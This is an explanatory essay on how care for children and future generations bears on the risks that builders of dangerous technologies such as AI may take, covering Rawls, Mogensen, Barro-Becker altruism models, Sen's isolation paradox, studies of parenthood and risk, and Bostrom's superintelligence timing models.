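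This also led Jonas to a strict view of gambling. People may stake what belongs to them, and they can hardly act without putting some of other people's interests at risk. But he held that nobody may stake humanity's existence for the sake of progress, however attractive. He was more willing to allow great risks to avert a greater disaster. A builder could try to use that exception by claiming that his technology will save humanity from something worse, but he would have to show that the other danger was real.

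The parental model has two weaknesses. A newborn already exists, but people who may live in 300 years do not, so a newborn's appeal for care can't show that there ought to be future people at all. To show that, Jonas argues that living things strive to go on living, and that this purpose in nature shows existence is better than nothing. Many philosophers deny that one can derive a duty from a fact about nature in this way. The second weakness is political. A parent decides for a baby because the baby can't decide for itself, but most of the people a builder endangers today are adults. A founder who thought of the public as his children might conclude that he doesn't need to ask them.

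### Rawls's heads of families

John Rawls put parents into his theory of justice for a more technical reason. He imagined people choosing principles of justice from behind a veil of ignorance, where nobody knows his own talents, wealth or place in history. They are all contemporaries, and each wants only to do well for himself. As Picchio (2024) explains in *Rawls on Just Savings and Economic Growth*, such people have no reason to save anything for later generations, because they can keep everything and those generations can't retaliate.

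In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), Rawls explained why the parties would agree to save by assuming that they represent "family lines" and care about their descendants. But on the reading in *Environmental Ethics*, heads of families would care about the next generation and perhaps the one after that, whereas nuclear waste that leaks in two centuries would harm people about seven generations away.

In *Justice between generations* (1977), Jane English, a former student of Rawls, attacked the assumption. She argued that Rawls had obtained a duty to save only by building the motive for it into the premises. The assumption also leaves the size of the duty open. As *Jane English on Rawls and duties to future generations* recounts, she asked whether the heads of families would starve to send their children to college or merely buy a cheaper car. Some adults also have no children to save for, and some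 children have nobody in their household to save for them.

The same objections apply to basing builders' ethics on love for their own children. Without knowing how much a founder loves his children, we can't say which risks his love rules out, and we would have no argument to offer a founder without children. English proposed instead that the people behind the veil should come from different generations. Since any of them might belong to a later generation, they all have a reason to want the early generations to save. She thought saving would often require little sacrifice, because maintaining machines and recording knowledge takes far fewer resources than producing them again.

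Rawls dropped his assumption in *Political Liberalism* (1993). The parties are still contemporaries who do not know which generation they belong to, but they must now choose a savings principle that they would want all earlier generations to have followed. According to Picchio, Rawls credited Thomas Nagel and Parfit with the idea and acknowledged that English had reached it independently. A weakness of the new version is that the first generation to save gets nothing back. Picchio imagines a society in which every generation has a living standard of 2 if nobody saves. With saving, the first generation drops to 1, the second rises to 3 and later ones reach 5. He argues that the parties would accept the risk of being first, since the loss is tolerable and the possible gain is large.

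Under Rawls's later test, we would judge the risks of a dangerous technology by considering which gambles we would want our ancestors to have taken. If ten earlier generations had each accepted a 10% chance of extinction for the sake of faster progress, humanity would have had about a 35% chance of surviving to the present. But people who know that they exist also know that every earlier gamble paid off, so they might approve of gambles that were reckless at the time. *Jane English on Rawls and duties to future generations* considers including merely possible people in the choice, which would give some of the parties a reason to fear extinction. That revives the dispute over whether someone loses anything by never being born.

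### Does love fade with distance?

The Australian philosopher John Passmore tried to extend family love to distant generations. In *Man's Responsibility for Nature* (1974), he conceded that people don't love their grandchildren's grandchildren, whom they can't know. But he argued that loving a grandchild partly means hoping that she will have grandchildren of her own to love. Each generation cares about what the next one cares about, which forms a chain of love that runs far into the future.

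The chain describes well why many people mind what happens after their deaths, but it is less reliable as a safeguard. If each generation passed on half of its concern, only 1/1,024 would be left after ten generations. The chain also may not protect against slow dangers. If waste will take generations to leak, parents in every generation before the leak can see their own children grow up safely and leave the waste where it is. Passmore himself thought our duties were mainly to our immediate successors.

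If love does fade with each generation, perhaps we may care less about people the later they live. Mogensen defends a version of this view, which he calls discounting for kinship. Unlike pure time preference, it gives no weight to the date itself. A great-grandchild counts for less than a child because she is a more distant relation, and more distant descendants usually live later.

Mogensen accepts one of Parfit's points, that the weight can't keep falling at a constant rate. Kinship adds to what we owe any human being, so once it has faded, our descendants should still count as much as strangers do now. A discount of 1.5% a year, which the economist William Nordhaus used in his climate policy work, reduces a person's weight to about 1/1,710 after 500 years. Anyone who used kinship to defend that rate would have to value one member of their present family above 1,710 living strangers. Mogensen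 thinks this takes clan loyalty too far and suggests that the weight should never fall below about 1/500.

Kinship also gives an individual no reason to discount people outside his family. To a childless Norwegian, a farmer in Malawi today and one in 2300 may be equally unrelated. Mogensen answers that people can have reasons together that none of them has alone. Suppose Hiroko's son, Nadezhda's daughter and an unrelated child are drowning, and the two mothers can save exactly two of them if they work together. Neither mother has a reason of her own to prefer the other's child to the unrelated one, but together they have most reason to save their own two children. In the same way, present humanity as a whole can regard the next generation as its children and all later generations as more distant descendants.

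Mogensen has in mind problems that call for international coordination, including climate change, dangerous biotechnology and AI. The discount belongs to present humanity as a whole, so the founder of a company acting alone can't claim it. It is also hard to say what kind of group present humanity is, since it has no way of making decisions, and Mogensen leaves that question open.

Even if humanity could discount in this way, the distant future would still carry great weight. If the 10¹⁴ people in Greaves and MacAskill's lower estimate each counted for 1/500 of a living person, together they would count as much as 200 billion living people, 25 times the number now alive. Mogensen accepts that present people may therefore have to make very great sacrifices for those who come later. He also thinks that most of the extra weight we give to close relatives is permitted but not required, so a generation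 could choose to discount its remote descendants less than it is permitted to.

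## How does care for descendants enter a personal decision?

Mogensen asks how much less people may care about their remote descendants. Economists start from how much a person actually cares about her own child and work out what she would sacrifice for later generations.

### A weight that passes down the line

Call the welfare that a builder gets from her own life *u*₀. It covers her health, income and pleasures, but leaves out whatever she gains from seeing her child do well. Her welfare all told is *V*₀. If she has one child, and *b* measures how much she cares about that child's welfare, then:

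*V*₀ = *u*₀ + *bV*₁

Here *V*₁ is the child's welfare in the same full sense, so it already includes the child's care for a child of his own: *V*₁ = *u*₁ + *bV*₂. Substituting this into the first equation, and repeating the step for every later generation, gives:

*V*₀ = *u*₀ + *bu*₁ + *b*²*u*₂ + *b*³*u*₃ + …

Generation *k* therefore has weight *b*ᵏ, which quantifies Passmore's chain of love. Nesje (2022) notes in *Cross-Dynastic Intergenerational Altruism* that economists' models of families typically follow a version that Robert Barro published in 1974.

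The weights of all later generations add up to *b*/(1 − *b*). If *b* is 0.5, the sum is 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 and so on, which equals 1, so all later generations together count as much as the builder. If *b* is 0.9, together they count nine times as much as she does, and even the tenth generation has about a third of her weight.

Suppose every generation's life is worth 1, and rushing a product would make the builder's own life 10% better but might cause a catastrophe that destroyed the value of every later life. She would accept up to a 10% chance of the catastrophe if *b* is 0.5, but only 1.1% if *b* is 0.9. If the product would also make every later life 10% better, these limits rise to about 18% and 10%, because her care for descendants now gives her a reason for rushing as well as a reason against it.

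### How many children there are

*A Reformulation of the Economic Theory of Fertility* (Becker and Barro, 1988) lets parents choose how many children to have as well as how much to consume. If every parent has *n* children and gives each a weight of *a*, the next generation has a total weight of *na*, and generation *k* has a total weight of (*na*)ᵏ.

With two children at 0.5 each, *na* is 1 and every generation has the same combined weight. The four grandchildren, for example, count for a quarter each, which adds up to 1. The total over all generations is then infinite, and a builder can't compare two policies by their totals if both are infinite. She has to stop counting at some generation or allow for the chance that humanity won't last. A constant 10% chance of extinction in each generation would make the expected total nine, the same as for an only child with a weight of 0.9.

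These results depend on the second child getting as much weight as the first. If a parent divides a fixed 0.5 among however many children she has, the total weight halves with each generation, as before. In lecture notes on Becker's work, Heckman (2020) makes the general point that the degree of altruism per child sets the rate at which the family discounts between generations.

The model is also relevant to Roher's question about whether to have a child. Becker and Barro conclude that, in an open economy, people have more children if they are more altruistic or if children's chances of survival are growing faster, and fewer if technical progress is faster. *Fertility Choice in a Model of Economic Growth* (Barro and Becker, 1989) extends the analysis to a closed economy, where family size and interest rates affect each other. We can infer little from either result about a parent who expects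 a new technology to kill everyone, because that would be a sudden break in survival rather than a trend.

### What a loving parent wants for a child

A parent can care about a child in several ways, which lead to different views of a risky technology. Suppose a new treatment would cure an adult daughter's chronic pain but has a 2% chance of killing her. She has thought it over and wants the treatment.

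A father who cares about his daughter's welfare as she herself judges it will want the treatment to exist, because she believes it makes her life better in expectation. Economists call this pure or non-paternalistic altruism, and it is the kind in the equations above. It automatically extends to later generations, since the daughter's welfare includes her care for her own children.

Another father cares about particular goods for his daughter, above all that she stays alive, so he may oppose the treatment even though she wants it. He might also object to an AI that left her rich, idle and content, because he wants her to have work that matters. Nesje and Asheim (2016), in *Intergenerational altruism*, call altruism paternalistic when it leaves out the descendants' own concern for their descendants. A parent with this kind of altruism will protect his great-grandchildren only if he also cares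 about them directly.

A third father enjoys giving, a pleasure economists call a warm glow. Because his pleasure depends on what he hands over, he may be keen to leave his daughter shares in the company that makes the treatment but take little interest in its safety record. She would not recognise a launch delayed for safety as a present from him. He also has no reason to protect descendants to whom he will never give anything.

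Pure altruism is the most respectful of the three when the child is an adult. It is harder to apply to a baby, who has no opinion about risk, so her parents have to guess what she will want. The technology may also shape what she wants. A girl who grows up with AI companions may be happy in a world that would appall her parents, and a parent who considers only her future satisfaction would have no reason to object.

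### A grandmother's plans for her son

In the simple model, the builder cares about her grandchildren only through her child. Many grandparents would say they also love their grandchildren directly. *A Theory of Intergenerational Altruism* (Galperti and Strulovici, 2017) shows that this direct love makes a family's plans inconsistent over time if every generation has the same preferences.

Suppose a man gives his own life a weight of 1 and his daughter's a weight of 0.5, so she counts half as much to him as he does. His mother gives a weight of 0.5 to his welfare and a further 0.2 directly to her granddaughter's. Her granddaughter's life then has a total weight of 0.45 for her (0.25 through her son and 0.2 directly), nearly equal to the 0.5 she gives her son's own life.

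Each generation of this family wants the next one to be more generous than it is willing to be itself. Suppose the family owns a store of toxic waste, and repairing it in the son's time would leave him worse off by 1 and his daughter better off by 1.5. The grandmother wants him to do it, because his loss counts as 0.5 to her and her granddaughter's gain counts as 0.675. He refuses, because he would lose 1 himself and his daughter's gain counts as only 0.75 to him. If the repair had been due in the grandmother's own time, with a loss of 1 to her and a gain of 1.5 to her son, she would have refused too.

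If the grandmother cared about her granddaughter only indirectly, through her son, she and her son could not disagree in this way. She would give her son a weight of 0.5 and her granddaughter 0.25, the same two-to-one ratio that her son uses. Galperti and Strulovici argue that the inconsistency follows from a deeper form of altruism, and that this weakens the usual case for treating the inconsistency as irrational.

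A builder faces the same temptation when she plans to launch now and leave the next generation to pay for safety. She may sincerely want them to pay, but if they are like her, they will want to leave the cost to the generation after them. A law requiring them to pay would serve her wishes better than advice, though they might repeal it.

### The Ramsey formula

The weights so far apply to welfare, but many decisions concern money, and an extra dollar does less for a rich person than for a poor one. Economists combine the two considerations in a formula named after the Cambridge mathematician and philosopher Frank Ramsey:

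*r* = *δ* + *ηg*

- *r* is the yearly rate at which to discount future consumption.
- *δ* is the rate of discount on welfare itself, including any pure time preference.
- *g* is the yearly growth of consumption per person.
- *η* measures how fast an extra dollar loses value as people get richer. If *η* is 1, a dollar is worth half as much to someone with twice the income. If *η* is 2, it is worth a quarter as much.

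The family weight *b* corresponds to an annual rate *δ*. If a generation lasts 30 years, a *b* of 0.5 is equivalent to a *δ* of about 2.3%, and a *b* of 0.9 to about 0.35%. At Nordhaus's rate of 1.5%, each generation gives the next about 64% of the weight it gives itself.

If *δ* = 1.5%, *η* = 2 and *g* = 2%, then *r* is 5.5%, and preventing $1 million of damage in 100 years is worth about $4,700 today. With *δ* at zero, it would be worth about $20,000. That is still a heavy discount, but only because we expect our descendants to be about seven times as rich as we are. If a technology went wrong and consumption shrank by 1% a year instead, with *δ* still at zero, *r* would be −2% and preventing the same damage would be worth about $7.5 million.

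Of the three quantities on the right, *g* is a forecast. *δ* is an ethical choice when a government sets it, and strong longtermists allow no pure time preference in it. *η* is partly factual, because it reflects how much satisfaction a dollar buys at different incomes, and partly ethical, because a planner who uses it is also deciding how much to mind inequality between generations. Nesje and Piacquadio (2026), in *Intergenerational Discounting and Inequality*, study ways of setting the attitude to time separately from the attitude to inequality. The choice has practical consequences, since the Danish finance ministry's guidelines on cost-benefit analysis include the classic Ramsey rule (University of Copenhagen, 2025).

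A builder deciding how much to leave her own children can treat *δ* and *η* as facts about her preferences. But once her decision endangers other families, she is making an ethical choice on their behalf. The formula is also a poor guide to decisions that risk extinction, because it compares small changes in the consumption of people who will exist anyway.

### Remote descendants belong to many families

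The simple model also treats each family as a separate line, although lines merge whenever two people have a child. Herman Daly and John Cobb point out in *For the Common Good* (1989) that your remote descendant also descends from many other people now alive, most of whom you could not identify. Fourteen of your great-great-grandchild's sixteen great-great-grandparents may be strangers to you and your partner, and anything you do for that child you also do for those strangers' descendant.

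Nesje models this merging as a chance that a family's descendants end up in another family. Suppose there are two families, and in each generation a descendant has an 80% chance of staying in the line and a 20% chance of marrying into the other. The chance that a builder's descendants are still in her own line is 68% after two generations, 54% after five and about 50% after ten. With *N* families, this chance tends towards 1/*N*. A builder who cares only about her own descendants but looks far enough ahead ends up caring about every family equally.

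When many people share a descendant, more people have a reason to protect that descendant, but each has less reason to act. Protecting the distant future becomes a public good, like clean air, which benefits people whether or not they helped provide it. Each of a child's sixteen great-great-grandparents would be glad if the other fifteen made the sacrifices.

People may also care about other families' children for their own sake. Nesje models people who do, but who can leave their savings only to their own child. Suppose again that there are two families, and each gives its own next generation a weight of 0.5 and the other family's 0.2. Acting alone, each family saves 58% of its wealth. If the two could agree on a common rate, both would prefer 70%, because each also values the benefit to the other's child. If the 0.2 were spread over a very large number of other families, the rate each family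 chose alone would fall to 50%, the same as if nobody cared about other families' children.

Economists often infer how much people value the future from how much they save. Kenneth Arrow observed that we save partly for our own heirs, so we are in effect already discounting their welfare. But saving may show mainly what people will do for their own heirs. Nesje calculates that the 1.5% annual rate at which Nordhaus discounts future welfare should drop to 1.2% if people also give other families' children, taken together, a tenth of the weight they give their own. At a fifth of the weight, the rate should drop to 0.9%, which would raise the weight on welfare a century from now by 81%.

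### Sen's isolation paradox

Amartya Sen described the same gap in a simpler model in 1961. In it, every family would sign an agreement requiring them all to save more for the next generation, but no family would save more on its own. He called this the isolation paradox and returned to it in *Isolation, Assurance and the Social Rate of Discount* (Sen 1967).

According to Nesje, the paradox arises when people favour themselves over their contemporaries more strongly than they favour their own children over other children. An example is someone who values herself as much as 100 strangers, but her son only as much as 10 strangers' children.

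Economists have disputed what the isolation paradox implies for public policy. In *The Isolation Paradox and the Discount Rate for Benefit-Cost Analysis*, Warr and Wright (1981) use a three-period model to find that the market rate is the right discount rate for public projects whether or not the paradox exists. Their objection concerns discount rates, and it has less force when one family's restraint directly protects other families' children, as it does with a technology that could harm everybody.

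Suppose ten builders, each with one child, are racing to launch a dangerous technology. Any of them can delay to make it safer. A delay costs the builder 1 and gives every builder's child a benefit of 0.3. A mother who counts only herself and her own child, and gives them equal weight, faces these results:

| Other builders who delay | She launches | She delays |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | −0.7 |
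| Three | 0.9 | 0.2 |
| All nine | 2.7 | 2.0 |

Whatever the others do, she is 0.7 better off if she launches. The other nine reason the same way, so nobody delays and everyone gets 0. If all ten had delayed, each would have gained 2. She loves her child as much as herself, but that is not enough to make her delay. Delaying alone would be worthwhile only if she counted the child more than three times as heavily as herself.

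Delay is much easier to justify if she also cares a little about the other children. Delaying when no one else does becomes worthwhile once she gives each of the other nine about 26% of the weight she gives her own child. With more builders, concern for her own child is less likely to be enough by itself. If there were 100 builders and each delay gave each child only 0.03, she would have to count her own child 33 times as heavily as herself, whereas a weight of about 33% on each of the others would still be enough.

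Greater love can even make things worse. Suppose the child's inheritance shrinks by 1 if his mother's company loses its lead. If she alone delays, he loses 1 and gains 0.3, so the more she loves him, the more she wants to launch. Nesje and Asheim discuss a climate model of this kind, in which parents provide for their children by building up capital that pollutes. Cleaner capital is available but less productive, and each family is too small for its own choice to affect the climate. Parents who love their descendants more therefore save more, which causes more pollution.

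They compare this with a model by Larry Karp in which the actors are whole countries, large enough to affect the climate, and the amount of capital is fixed. In Karp's model, stronger altruism reduces emissions. A dominant builder is more like one of these countries, since her own delay would noticeably lower the danger to her child. A small company among many rivals is closer to the families in the first model, and its founder may conclude that she can help her son most by making him rich.

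An agreement could help even if some builders did not join. In the example with ten builders, four who delayed together would each gain 0.2 while the other six carried on. But each of the four would gain a further 0.7 by breaking the agreement, so they would need a way to enforce it.

Enforcement matters less in what Sen called the assurance problem, where people are willing to do their part as long as they know others will. Suppose a builder who delays loses 1 only because rivals get ahead, and loses just 0.2 when everyone waits. If a mother were sure the other nine would delay, she would lose 0.2 and gain 0.3 by joining them, so she would keep her promise without being forced to. She would still launch if she expected the others to launch. Builders in this position need reliable information about what their rivals are doing, and their love for their own children gives them a reason to share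 it.

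## Do parents in fact choose more cautiously?

In the example of the ten builders, a mother's choice depends on how heavily she weighs her child against herself and against other people's children. Nobody seems to have studied whether having a child changes the choices of real people who build dangerous technologies, so the evidence has to come from ordinary parents, politicians and executives. Much of it concerns attitudes, such as how willing people say they are to take risks, and their decisions may not match those attitudes.

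### Willingness to take risks around a birth

The best evidence on new parents comes from a large German household survey. In seven years between 2004 and 2012 it asked people how willing they were to take risks, on a scale from 0 (not at all) to 10 (very). Görlitz and Tamm (2015), in *Parenthood and Risk Preferences*, analysed the answers of about 29,000 people, of whom 1,243 had their first child during that time. They compared each person's answers with the same person's answers in other years, so a lasting difference between parents and childless people could not pass for an effect of the birth. These are some of the changes they estimated, in points on the scale, relative to more than three years before the birth:

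| Time | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| Two years before the birth | −0.25 | −0.32 |
| First year after the birth | −0.60 | −0.36 |
| Child aged 1 | −0.42 | −0.42 |
| Child aged 5 | −0.53 | −0.30 |
| Child aged 10 to 12 | −0.38 | −0.29 |
| Child aged 16 to 18 | −0.11 | −0.18 |

These changes are modest. The average man in the survey scored 0.87 points higher than the average woman, and the largest change in fathers is less than half that gap. A second child made no measurable difference. Görlitz and Tamm conclude that the effect disappears as the child grows up. For men, it stops being statistically significant when the child is about six, but the estimates hardly shrink until the child's teens, so fathers may still be more cautious after the child turns six.

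The change begins two years before the birth, so the baby can't have caused all of it. Couples may become more careful as they settle down and plan a family. Or people may start families once they have become more careful, in which case a child would be a sign of caution rather than a cause.

Answers to the survey question predict how people behave in lotteries for real money. But *Parenthood, risk attitudes and risky behavior* (Görlitz and Tamm, 2020) found that although new parents said they had become more cautious, parenthood had no effect on their risky behaviour in the labour market.

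Even if parents do become more cautious, that would not necessarily make a technology safer. The question is about risk in general, and a new parent may think first of her own health and income. An engineer who has become less willing to risk her salary might be slower to contradict her boss or resign from a reckless company.

### Concern for the environment

A child born today may be alive in 80 years, so we might expect new parents to worry more about slow dangers such as climate change. In *The impact of parenthood on environmental attitudes and behaviour*, Thomas, Fisher and colleagues (2017) call this the legacy hypothesis. They tested it on a representative British sample of 18,176 people, who answered the same questions in 2009–2010 and again about three years later. In between, 1,656 of them had a child, and for 740 it was their first.

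Thomas and colleagues looked at three attitudes and eleven habits, and corrected for the likelihood that some of so many comparisons would look significant by chance. Three changes among people with a new baby remained significant, all for the worse. New parents became slightly less likely to put on more clothes instead of turning up the heating, to use public transport instead of the car, and to share car journeys. Each habit fell by 0.11 to 0.15 points on a five-point scale. The only improvement was among first-time parents who had already been more concerned about the environment than most. Their desire to live more sustainably grew slightly, but their habits did not improve.

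These results may be a poor measure of how much parents care about the future, because a baby needs a warm house and is awkward to take on a bus. The survey also relied on people's own reports and left out voting and campaigning, which might let a worried parent do more good than wearing a jumper to save on heating.

In *Does having children increase environmental concern?*, Milfont, Poortinga and Sibley (2020) used seven yearly surveys of some 23,000 New Zealanders and registered their main analysis in advance. They tested whether people's beliefs about climate change and willingness to make sacrifices for the environment changed suddenly when a child was born or gradually afterwards. They found neither kind of change in mothers or fathers. First-time parents seemed to become slightly more certain that climate change is real, but this result was not statistically significant after correction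 for multiple comparisons.

Only about 400 of the 1,522 births in the New Zealand data were first births, which may be too few to reveal a small effect. Milfont and colleagues also suggest that concern might dip while a child is small and recover later, and six years of data may not be enough to show that. But if becoming a parent made people much more concerned about the future, two surveys of this size should have detected it.

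### Legislators and executives with daughters

Most parents in these surveys had little power over anyone outside their families. Research on people who do have such power has mostly compared those with daughters to those with sons. This comparison is useful because a child's sex is close to random, whereas people choose whether to have children, but it can't show how parents differ from childless people.

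*Female Socialization* (Washington, 2008) found that among members of the US Congress with the same number of children, each additional daughter made a legislator more likely to vote liberally, especially on reproductive rights. The study became well known as evidence that children can change their parents' politics. But in 2019, Mia Costa and colleagues repeated the test on later congresses and found little sign of the effect. They suggested that growing hostility between the parties had made it harder for legislators to vote on personal convictions.

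Green, Hyman-Metzger and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting a Natural Experiment*, tested that explanation by collecting data on 20 congresses, starting in 1981. If party hostility had suppressed the effect, the effect should have been strongest in the early years, but they found none then either. For the four congresses that Washington studied, they estimated that each daughter raised a legislator's score on women's issues by 0.056, on a scale where the two parties were 0.649 apart. Over all 20 congresses, the estimate fell to 0.019, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.010 to 0.049, so the true effect may well be zero.

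Green and colleagues find no fault with Washington's methods. The legislators who happened to serve in her period show the pattern throughout their careers, while the others show, if anything, a slight opposite pattern. Researchers could look for such an effect in many parliaments, courts and periods, and they are more likely to publish the cases where they find one.

That is a reason to be careful with a similar result about business. *Shaped by Their Daughters* (Cronqvist and Yu, 2017) studied 416 chief executives of large American companies between 1992 and 2012. If the chief executive had a daughter, the company's rating for social responsibility was about 9.1% higher than that of the median firm. This was about a quarter of the effect of having a female chief executive. The effect was similar among companies that had changed their chief executive, which makes it less likely that executives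 with daughters simply end up at more responsible firms.

Cronqvist and Yu could not find information about every executive's children, and 416 people is a small sample for detecting an effect that proved so fragile in Congress. The rating also does not measure caution. The largest contributions came from diversity, the environment and relations with employees, and a company can score well on all of these while developing a product that might kill people.

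### Sons and the draft

The clearest evidence that children affect powerful people's decisions comes from votes on conscription. In *No Kin In The Game*, McGuirk, Hilger and Miller (2017) compared the votes of US legislators who had a son of draft age with those of legislators who had a daughter of the same age. The votes ran from 1917 to 1974, a period that covers both world wars, Korea and Vietnam, and 58% of them favoured conscription. Having a son of draft age lowered support by 7 to 11 percentage points, and the result was much the same when the researchers followed individual legislators as their children grew into or out of the age range.

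McGuirk and colleagues conclude that self-interest explains the change in these fathers' votes better than new information does. A father who had learned from his son's position what the draft did to every family should have gone on opposing it after his son was safe. But legislators were 12.7 percentage points more likely to vote for conscription a year after their youngest son had become too old for it than a year before. Having a son of draft age also did not make them less hawkish on matters unrelated to the draft.

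These legislators had a new reason for caution and acted on it, but that reason applied only to a particular danger to a particular child. Their votes were not necessarily better. Someone who thinks conscription was needed to defeat Hitler will think some fathers voted wrongly out of love for their sons. But if the fathers were right about the harm of war, their colleagues without sons at risk gave it too little weight.

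A builder's child could die in an extinction at any age, so a builder who fears one would have a lasting motive to be cautious. But a builder who delays a launch may lose the company, while a legislator risked fairly little by voting against the draft.

### Prompts and procedures

If thinking about children makes people more cautious, builders without children might benefit from it too. In an experiment by Johnson (2014), which Thomas and colleagues describe, people judged the risk of asbestos more harshly when asked to imagine themselves as parents. Having children at home appeared to make no difference.

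Zaval, Markowitz and Weber (2015) asked people to write about what they would like future generations to remember them for. According to Milfont and colleagues, these people then gave more to an environmental charity than a control group did, and said they would do more for the environment. The donations were actual decisions, but small ones that people made soon after writing. The effect would have to last for months to make a builder under commercial pressure more cautious.

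A group can also appoint someone to speak for those who come later. In *Negotiating with the Future* (2017), Yoshio Kamijo and colleagues had small groups in a laboratory choose between an option that paid them more and one that left more for the groups after them. In ordinary groups, 28% of participants chose the sustainable option. In groups where some members had to negotiate for the next generation, 60% did. Those members did not need to be related to the people they represented.

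Voting can protect later groups even when some voters don't care about them. In *Cooperating with the Future* (2014), Oliver Hauser and colleagues gave groups of five a pool of 100 units, from which each person could take up to 20. If the group took no more than 50, the pool refilled for the next group. When people decided individually, they almost always depleted the pool, mainly because a minority took far more than their share. When everyone voted on how much to take and each person received the median of the votes, they consistently preserved it. Voting kept the minority from taking too much, and it reassured people who were willing to hold back only if others did.

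But voting worked only when it bound everybody. The same applies to the racing builders, since an agreement among four companies does little to restrain a fifth. The players in both experiments also knew how much their choices would harm the next group, and builders usually do not know this.

### How bad people think extinction is

In *The Psychology of Existential Risk* (2019), Stefan Schubert, Lucius Caviola and Nadira Faber gave about 2,500 people in Britain and the United States a comparison like Parfit's two wars, with three outcomes: no catastrophe, a catastrophe that kills 80% of people, and one that kills everyone. People agreed that extinction was the worst. But only about a quarter agreed with Parfit that the difference in badness was greater between the second and third outcomes than between the first and second.

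More people found extinction uniquely bad if the catastrophe sterilised people instead of killing them, or if participants were told explicitly that humanity would recover from the smaller disaster but not from the larger one. About three-quarters found it uniquely bad when they were told that survival would lead to a very good future. Schubert and his colleagues concluded that people usually focus on the immediate deaths and think about the lost future only when something draws their attention to it.

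This suggests a limit to what a builder learns by thinking of his children. He will picture their deaths, which are among the immediate deaths people already have in mind. If the lost future matters as much as longtermists believe, he would do better to think about the generations that would never be born.

### Builders with children

No published survey appears to compare parents' views on the risks of AI with those of childless people, or to make the same comparison among AI researchers. Even if parents were more worried, they might not act more cautiously, since the German parents who became warier of risk did not change how they behaved at work. It would be more useful to know whether builders delay more launches, or insist on more tests, after they have a child than before.

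Until someone finds that out, a company choosing between two equally good candidates to run its safety team has no reason to prefer the one with children. The draft votes do suggest that a builder might become more careful if he believed his own technology endangered his child. But fatherhood is least likely to restrain the builders who most underestimate the risk, because they see little or no danger to their children.

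## Does weight on future generations mean building more slowly?

A builder who becomes more careful after having a child still has to decide how fast to build. Delay gives her time to make a technology safer, but about 170,000 people die every day, and a technology that cured diseases or slowed ageing would save more of them the sooner it came. People born in 300 years lose nothing from the delay, provided that the technology exists by then and nobody has destroyed the world. The right pace therefore depends on how she weighs people alive now against people born later.

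### Bostrom's two answers

The philosopher Nick Bostrom has worked on both sides of this question. In *Astronomical Waste* (2003), he took the impersonal view and showed that even a very long delay can be best if it lowers existential risk. Suppose humanity could flourish for a billion years. A delay of 10 million years would use up 1% of that time, so it would be about as bad as adding one percentage point to the risk of losing everything. A ten-year delay would be worthwhile if it cut the risk by more than 1 in 100 million.

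Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, instead takes the person-affecting view of building superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human. He compares building it to dangerous heart surgery for a patient who will otherwise die, rather than to Russian roulette, as some critics do. His reason is that everyone alive today will eventually die, and superintelligence might cure most causes of death. He concludes that existing people should often accept a high risk of catastrophe.

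The two papers are consistent because the first counts everyone who might ever live and the second leaves most of them out. Bostrom says he has left an impersonal analysis of when to build superintelligence for future work.

### The 97% threshold

Bostrom begins with a choice between launching superintelligence now and never launching it. He assumes that the average person has about 40 years left. If the launch succeeds, medicine gives everyone the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07% a year, and at that rate people live for another 1,400 years on average. If it fails, which has probability *x*, everyone dies at once. Launching raises life expectancy if:

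(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40, or *x* < 1 − 40/1,400 ≈ 97%

The result depends heavily on how many years of life superintelligence would add. If it added only 20, the threshold would drop from 97% to 33%. In an online discussion of the paper, Bostrom said it would be misleading to call a 97% risk "acceptable" on this basis. The calculation shows only the level of risk below which building superintelligence raises life expectancy, and it counts a person's thousandth year of life as worth as much as their next year.

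Bostrom relaxes that last assumption by using a figure from health economics, under which extra years are worth somewhat less the more of them a person has. This lowers the threshold only to about 93%. The adjustment is mild, since someone with these preferences would still accept up to a 40% chance of dying today to double her remaining years. Anyone who would refuse that bet is more cautious than he assumes.

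A stronger adjustment comes from what Bostrom calls the "full cup" view, that dying before about 70 is a misfortune but living far beyond that age adds little. On this view, the young have much to lose from an early launch and less to gain. Bostrom rejects it, arguing that years after 70 seem less valuable now because illness and loneliness are so common then. He cites a study of hospital patients over 80, most of whom would give up at most a month of a remaining year for excellent health. This shows that old people value their remaining months highly, but we can infer little from it about the value of a ninth century of life.

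The threshold is also high because the only alternative considered is never launching. Suppose humanity faces a 0.1% chance of extinction each year, and a successful launch would cut this to 0.01%. Humanity can then expect to last 1,000 years without the technology and 10,000 with it. Someone who cared only about how long humanity lasts would accept up to a 90% risk of immediate extinction rather than never launch. But launching now may be much worse than launching in ten years, even if it is better than never launching.

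### When waiting makes the launch safer

In Bostrom's next model, safety work gradually reduces the risk, and the question becomes how long to wait. Let *m*₀ be the yearly hazard rate before a launch and *m*₁ the lower rate after a successful one, so that survivors of the launch can expect 1/*m*₁ more years. Let *p* be the chance that a launch now would kill everyone, and let safety work reduce *p* at a rate *r*. For a short delay, the gains and losses per year of waiting are:

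- Safety work raises the chance of a successful launch by *rp*, which is worth *rp*/*m*₁ years.
- People live through the waiting time itself, which is worth 1 year.
- People have a chance *m*₀ of dying before the launch, which costs them (1 − *p*)/*m*₁ years.

Waiting stops being worthwhile when the gains equal the loss:

*rp*/*m*₁ + 1 = *m*₀(1 − *p*)/*m*₁

Multiplying by *m*₁ and rearranging gives the level of risk at which to launch:

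*p* = (*m*₀ − *m*₁)/(*m*₀ + *r*)

The cases below come from putting numbers into Bostrom's formula, and he does not work them out himself. They assume that the risk starts at 20% and falls by 10% a year, which makes *r* about 0.105. For individuals, *m*₁ is 1/1,400. For humanity, the hazard rate is the rate of extinction, which is 0.1% a year before the launch and 0.01% a year after it.

| Whose survival counts | Launch when the risk is at most | Wait |
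|---|---|---|
| A person with 10 years left | 48% | None |
| A person with 40 years left | 18.6% | 0.7 years |
| A child with 75 years left | 10.6% | 6 years |
| A parent with 40 years left and that child, equally | About 15% | 2.9 years |
| Humanity as a whole | 0.8% | 30 years |

The person with ten years left is in a hurry because she has roughly a 1 in 10 chance of dying each year she waits. Humanity's chance of dying out each year is only 1 in 1,000, so it can wait until the launch is far safer. If the parent gave all the weight to her child, she would wait six years, which is still only a fifth of the wait that is best for humanity.

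Concern for later generations does not always favour so long a wait. If other dangers gave humanity a 1% chance of extinction every year, the best wait would fall to about eight years, and the risk at launch would be 8.6%. But if the technology did nothing to reduce those dangers, *m*₁ would equal *m*₀, the formula would give zero, and humanity's survival would provide no reason to launch at any level of risk. The case for launching on humanity's behalf therefore depends on AI ending the time of perils.

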